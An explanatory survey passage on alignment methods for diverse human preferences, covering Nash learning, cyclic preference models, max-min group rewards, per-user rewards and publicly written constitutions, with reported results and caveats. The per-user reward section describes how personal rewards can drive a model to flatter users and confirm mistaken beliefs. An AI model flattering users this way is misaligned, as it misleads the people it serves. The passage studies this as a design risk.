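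Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium reflects the diversity of people's preferences better than RLHF does. In their example, three nearly equal groups form a cycle. Moving about one person in a hundred between groups can change the one answer the RLHF policy gives, but it changes the equilibrium policy's probabilities by only about a percentage point. This advantage depends on the cycle. If there are just two responses and 51% of people prefer A, the equilibrium policy always answers A, and it switches entirely to B if A's support falls to 49%. The policy randomises when majorities conflict, but it never gives the response preferred by a minority that loses to a consistent majority.

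A KL penalty makes these results less extreme, as it does in RLHF. Suppose the reference policy names the three colours equally often. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the equilibrium policy answers blue 64% of the time, red 31% and green 5%. With a weight of 0.01, it nearly always answers blue. These weights aren't comparable with those in RLHF, because win probabilities lie between 0 and 1 while rewards have no fixed range.

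### Approaching the equilibrium through self-play

In self-play, the policy competes against versions of itself. It writes a response, an opponent writes another, and the preference model's estimate serves as the reward. Training against the latest version, the obvious method, may never settle when preferences form a cycle, because C is the best reply to A, B is the best reply to C, and A is the best reply to B. With many standard methods, only the average of the successive policies converges, so a developer would have to keep and combine many old policies, which takes a lot of storage and computation for large language models.

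Munos and colleagues' method, Nash-MD, uses a blend of the current policy and the reference policy as the opponent. They prove that the latest policy then approaches the equilibrium. After T exact updates with a KL penalty of weight τ, its KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most

$$\frac{8}{\tau^2(T+1)}$$

With τ at 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence of 0.01 takes about 80,000 updates. This is a worst case, but the proof also assumes that training can set each response's probability separately, which a real network can't do.

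The method was tested on summarizing Reddit posts, with the language model PaLM 2 as the judge. A larger share of the reference policy makes the opponent weaker.

| Share of the reference policy in the opponent | Preferred to RLHF's summaries |
|---|---:|
| None (pure self-play) | 48.9% |
| One eighth | 59.8% |
| One quarter | 51.9% |
| Three eighths | 56.1% |
| One half | 50.1% |
| Three quarters | 28.4% |
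| All | 14.8% |

The best version of Nash learning clearly beat RLHF, but the version most similar to it only roughly matched RLHF. RLHF beat the starting model 99% of the time, so the choice between the two methods mattered much less than using either one. Munos and colleagues say they did not aim to show that Nash learning is superior, and that a fair comparison would have to account for the quality of the reward and preference models.

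Searching for an equilibrium is also a harder optimisation problem than maximising a reward, as the survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard iterative approach may explore too few kinds of response, and that the resulting inefficiency can grow exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. The paper proposes a version that explores deliberately and avoids this growth.

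Practical versions of the method can lose the feature that motivated it. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt one called Direct Nash Optimization. In each round, the policy writes five responses to a prompt, GPT-4o adds its own, and GPT-4o rates all six from 0 to 6. An ordinary DPO update then uses the pairs whose ratings differ enough. Because each response to a prompt gets a single rating, the resulting preferences can't form a cycle. This version is therefore repeated DPO on fresh responses, without the guarantee of reaching an equilibrium.

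Three rounds of training still raised Llama 3.1 8B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%. The rounds took about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o and 35 to 45 hours, with generation and training on four A100 GPUs. The average response grew from 2,237 to 3,786 characters, and in a parallel run with Mistral 7B it grew from 1,375 to 7,506. GPT-4o was the teacher, the opponent and the final judge, so part of the gain may come from learning to write like GPT-4o. Tsai and colleagues ran each setting once and did not test cyclic preferences.

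### Preference models that can represent a cycle

A model that compares responses in pairs is slow when there are many responses. Ranking 64 responses takes 64 scores from a reward model, but comparing every pair takes 2,016 comparisons. The order of the two responses in a pair can also change the model's answer. The General Preference Model, from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, processes each response once and gives it a list of numbers instead of a single score.

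In the simplest case there are two numbers, which we can picture as an arrow on a page. For arrows of length 1, the log-odds that people prefer response i to response j are

$$s(i \succ j) = c\,\sin(\theta_j - \theta_i)$$

where θ is an arrow's angle and c is a strength that the model sets for each prompt. Three arrows spaced 120 degrees apart form a cycle, since each one beats the next. With c at 0.8, each log-odds is 0.8 × 0.866, or 0.69, which reproduces the two-thirds majorities exactly. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case in which the arrows may have any length and all end on the same straight line. With more pairs of numbers, the model can match any pattern of pairwise preferences.

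On the four datasets built to contain cycles, the General Preference Model predicted 100% of the choices and a Bradley–Terry model predicted between 50% and 63%. A ranking of three responses can match at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so no reward model could have scored above 67%. The General Preference Model can therefore learn a cycle when a consistent rule produces one.

The General Preference Model's advantage over Bradley–Terry is less clear on ordinary benchmarks. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model scores the better of two responses higher, the General Preference Model reached 82.3% against Bradley–Terry's 74.9% when both used a 2-billion-parameter base model, and 91.9% against 90.6% with 8 billion parameters. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* retrained both kinds of model and tested them on the harder RewardBench 2, where the General Preference Model led only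 56.4% to 55.9% at the smaller size and the two tied at 70.1% at the larger.

That paper's own method adds a ranked part to a cyclic part:

$$s(i \succ j) = \big(r_i - r_j\big) + \mathbf{v}_i^{\top}W\,\mathbf{v}_j$$

The first part is an ordinary reward margin. The second works like the arrows, with W set so that swapping the two responses reverses the sign. Together they are meant to handle cases where one response beats all the others and the others form a cycle, which the General Preference Model can't always represent at a fixed size. On data built this way, accuracy plateaued at about 75% and then rose to 100%. A model would score 75% if it always recognised the best response, which settles three of the six pairs, and guessed on the other three.

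On RewardBench 2, the combined method scored 57.6% with the smaller base model and 71.0% with the larger, each about one percentage point above the better of the two older methods. A gain this small may not mean much, since removing a constraint that the theory requires raised accuracy from 70.7% to 71.3% in one of the paper's comparisons.

If real cycles are rare, these gains probably have another source. RewardBench contains separate pairs, and RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a model can pick a correct answer from among incorrect ones, so neither can reveal a circular preference. Using more numbers to represent each response may simply make a model more flexible or easier to train. The size of the cyclic part doesn't measure cycles in the data either, because in at least one trained model the cyclic and ranking parts did not separate cleanly, and the cyclic part may have absorbed some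 of the ranking.

Policies trained with the General Preference Model did not clearly improve. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* compared them after three rounds of training, using two methods. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Preference model size and training method | Bradley–Terry, raw | General, raw | Bradley–Terry, adjusted for length | General, adjusted for length |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
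| 2 billion, SPPO | 42.1% | 45.6% | 40.0% | 36.1% |
| 2 billion, GPO | 44.2% | 48.3% | 42.2% | 37.7% |
| 8 billion, SPPO | 40.9% | 41.6% | 42.6% | 39.5% |
| 8 billion, GPO | 38.6% | 41.5% | 40.4% | 39.0% |

The new model led in every raw comparison, probably because its policies wrote longer answers, but it trailed in every adjusted comparison.

### Raising the worst-off group

Neither a lottery nor a cyclic preference model protects a group that is always outvoted. MaxMin-RLHF, the method Chakraborty and colleagues proposed after showing how quickly a minority loses out, changes the objective:

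$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Each group has its own reward model, and training raises the average reward of whichever group currently has the lowest. If nobody has recorded the groups, the method infers them by assigning each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refitting the models, and repeating.

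Suppose response A is worth 1 to 90% of people and 0 to the other 10%, while response B is worth 0 to the 90% and 0.5 to the 10%. Always answering A gives an average benefit of 0.9. Ignoring the KL penalty, the max-min policy answers A a third of the time and B two thirds, so everyone gets 0.33, and the average falls by more than half. If a third response were worth 0.8 to everyone, the policy would always give that response, and the average would fall only to 0.8.

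Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method with GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2, using simulated groups. They report that win rates improved by more than 16% on average over standard RLHF and by more than 33% for minority groups, without harming the majority. The data in these tests did contain separate groups, whose members largely agreed with one another.

Group-robust optimisation applies the same idea without reward models. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) calculate a DPO-style loss for each group and give more weight to the group with the highest loss. Fine-tuning Gemma 2B this way on opinion-survey answers grouped by country improved results for the worst-served countries and narrowed the differences between countries.

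Both methods depend on comparing groups fairly, which is difficult. Rewards have no natural zero, so one group's rewards could all be higher than another's, which would stop the first group from counting as the worst off. Losses have a natural zero, but a group that answers by tossing coins has an average loss of at least 0.69 however good the policy is, so training may keep favouring the group with the noisiest labels. The developer also has to choose the right groups, and Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic details predict individual ratings poorly.

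Halpern and colleagues describe an alternative that doesn't require sorting people into groups. They fit a small set of reward models whose combined votes match people's vote share on each pair of responses. Three reward models that rank responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B would reproduce the two-thirds cycle. The developer could then show several answers, let the user choose a policy, or pick one at random each time.

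### One reward for each person

Gârbacea would go further and give every user a personal reward, so that people who want short answers could have them without imposing them on anyone else. She argues that this would help users with minority preferences without harming the majority, and cites gains of 15% to 30% from personalisation on a benchmark called LaMP. But LaMP mainly tests whether a model can predict things such as the rating someone gave a product or the headline they wrote, so these gains are indirect evidence about which answers people prefer.

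Few users will answer enough questions to train a reward model of their own. Suppose someone picks the option they prefer 80% of the time. The majority of their choices in five comparisons about length would be wrong about 6% of the time, which is tolerable. But testing ten independent traits this way would take 50 comparisons, and there would still be a 45% chance of getting at least one trait wrong.

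Most methods therefore share what they learn across users. A common approach is to write person u's reward as a weighted sum of shared components:

$$r_u(x,y)=\sum_k w_{u,k}\,r_k(x,y)$$

Some systems give each user a different weighting of shared reward components, which might correspond to detail, warmth or formality. Everyone's data help train the components, so the system only has to estimate a few weights for each new user. This works poorly for someone whose tastes don't fit the shared components. Other systems store a small add-on to the network for each user, or put the user's stated preferences and past conversations into the prompt, which requires no training.

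Personal rewards also remove a check on flattery. Under a pooled reward, people who don't share a user's mistaken belief can outvote that user's preference for hearing it confirmed. A reward fitted only to the user's own reactions includes no one else's preferences to offset it. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation may narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views, and Gârbacea accepts that filter bubbles, fixed values and psychological manipulation are real risks.

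Her answer is "bounded personalization", in which shared safety rules limit what any personal reward can change. This seems workable for tone and length. A request for help making a weapon affects people other than the user, so the user's preference can't settle it. Harder cases lie in between, such as how firmly a chatbot should correct a political falsehood its user believes. Someone still has to decide, for everyone, which questions are personal.

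### Letting the public write the rules

A developer can ask people to agree on general rules instead of choosing between responses. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues describe how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried this with about 1,000 Americans. Participants used Polis, an online discussion platform, to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The team turned the most widely supported proposals into a constitution, a list of principles that a language model uses to criticise, revise and compare responses during training.

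The team selected proposals using a measure that multiplies the rates of agreement in different opinion groups. If 90% of one group and 20% of another support a proposal, it scores 0.18. A proposal with 60% support in both groups scores 0.36, so it ranks higher even if the first group is large enough to give the first proposal more votes overall. This protects smaller groups from being outvoted, but someone still had to choose this aggregation rule.

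The public's constitution shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's own and emphasized objectivity and accessibility more. The team trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, and the two performed about equally well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, the public's model more often reframed the question positively instead of refusing.

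OpenAI's collective alignment project asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge responses to value-laden prompts, then compared their views with the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that participants mostly agreed with the document. The company adopted some changes based on their answers and declined others. The direct result was a revised document, so outsiders can't easily tell how much ChatGPT's behaviour changed.

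Neither project removes the shared reward. People vote on principles, and a language model or the developer applies them to individual responses. As Halpern and colleagues note, a constitution is itself produced by aggregating people's views, and someone must still use judgement when its principles conflict. But a written rule is easier for the public to read and dispute than a reward model's scores.

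### What developers use

Rules written by the public have had a small documented effect on products. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle on respecting disability rights, drawn from the Collective Constitutional AI project. OpenAI's revised Model Spec guides the models behind ChatGPT.

Developers also personalise models, mainly through the prompt. ChatGPT can use a user's saved instructions and past conversations, which changes its answers without training the model on a separate reward for that user.

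The evidence for the other methods comes from research models. Halpern and colleagues refer to "deployed" Nash learning but name no product. No developer of a leading chatbot appears to have said publicly that it trains with maximal lotteries, cyclic preference models, max-min group rewards or a reward model for each user. Companies publish little about their training, so some may use these methods anyway.
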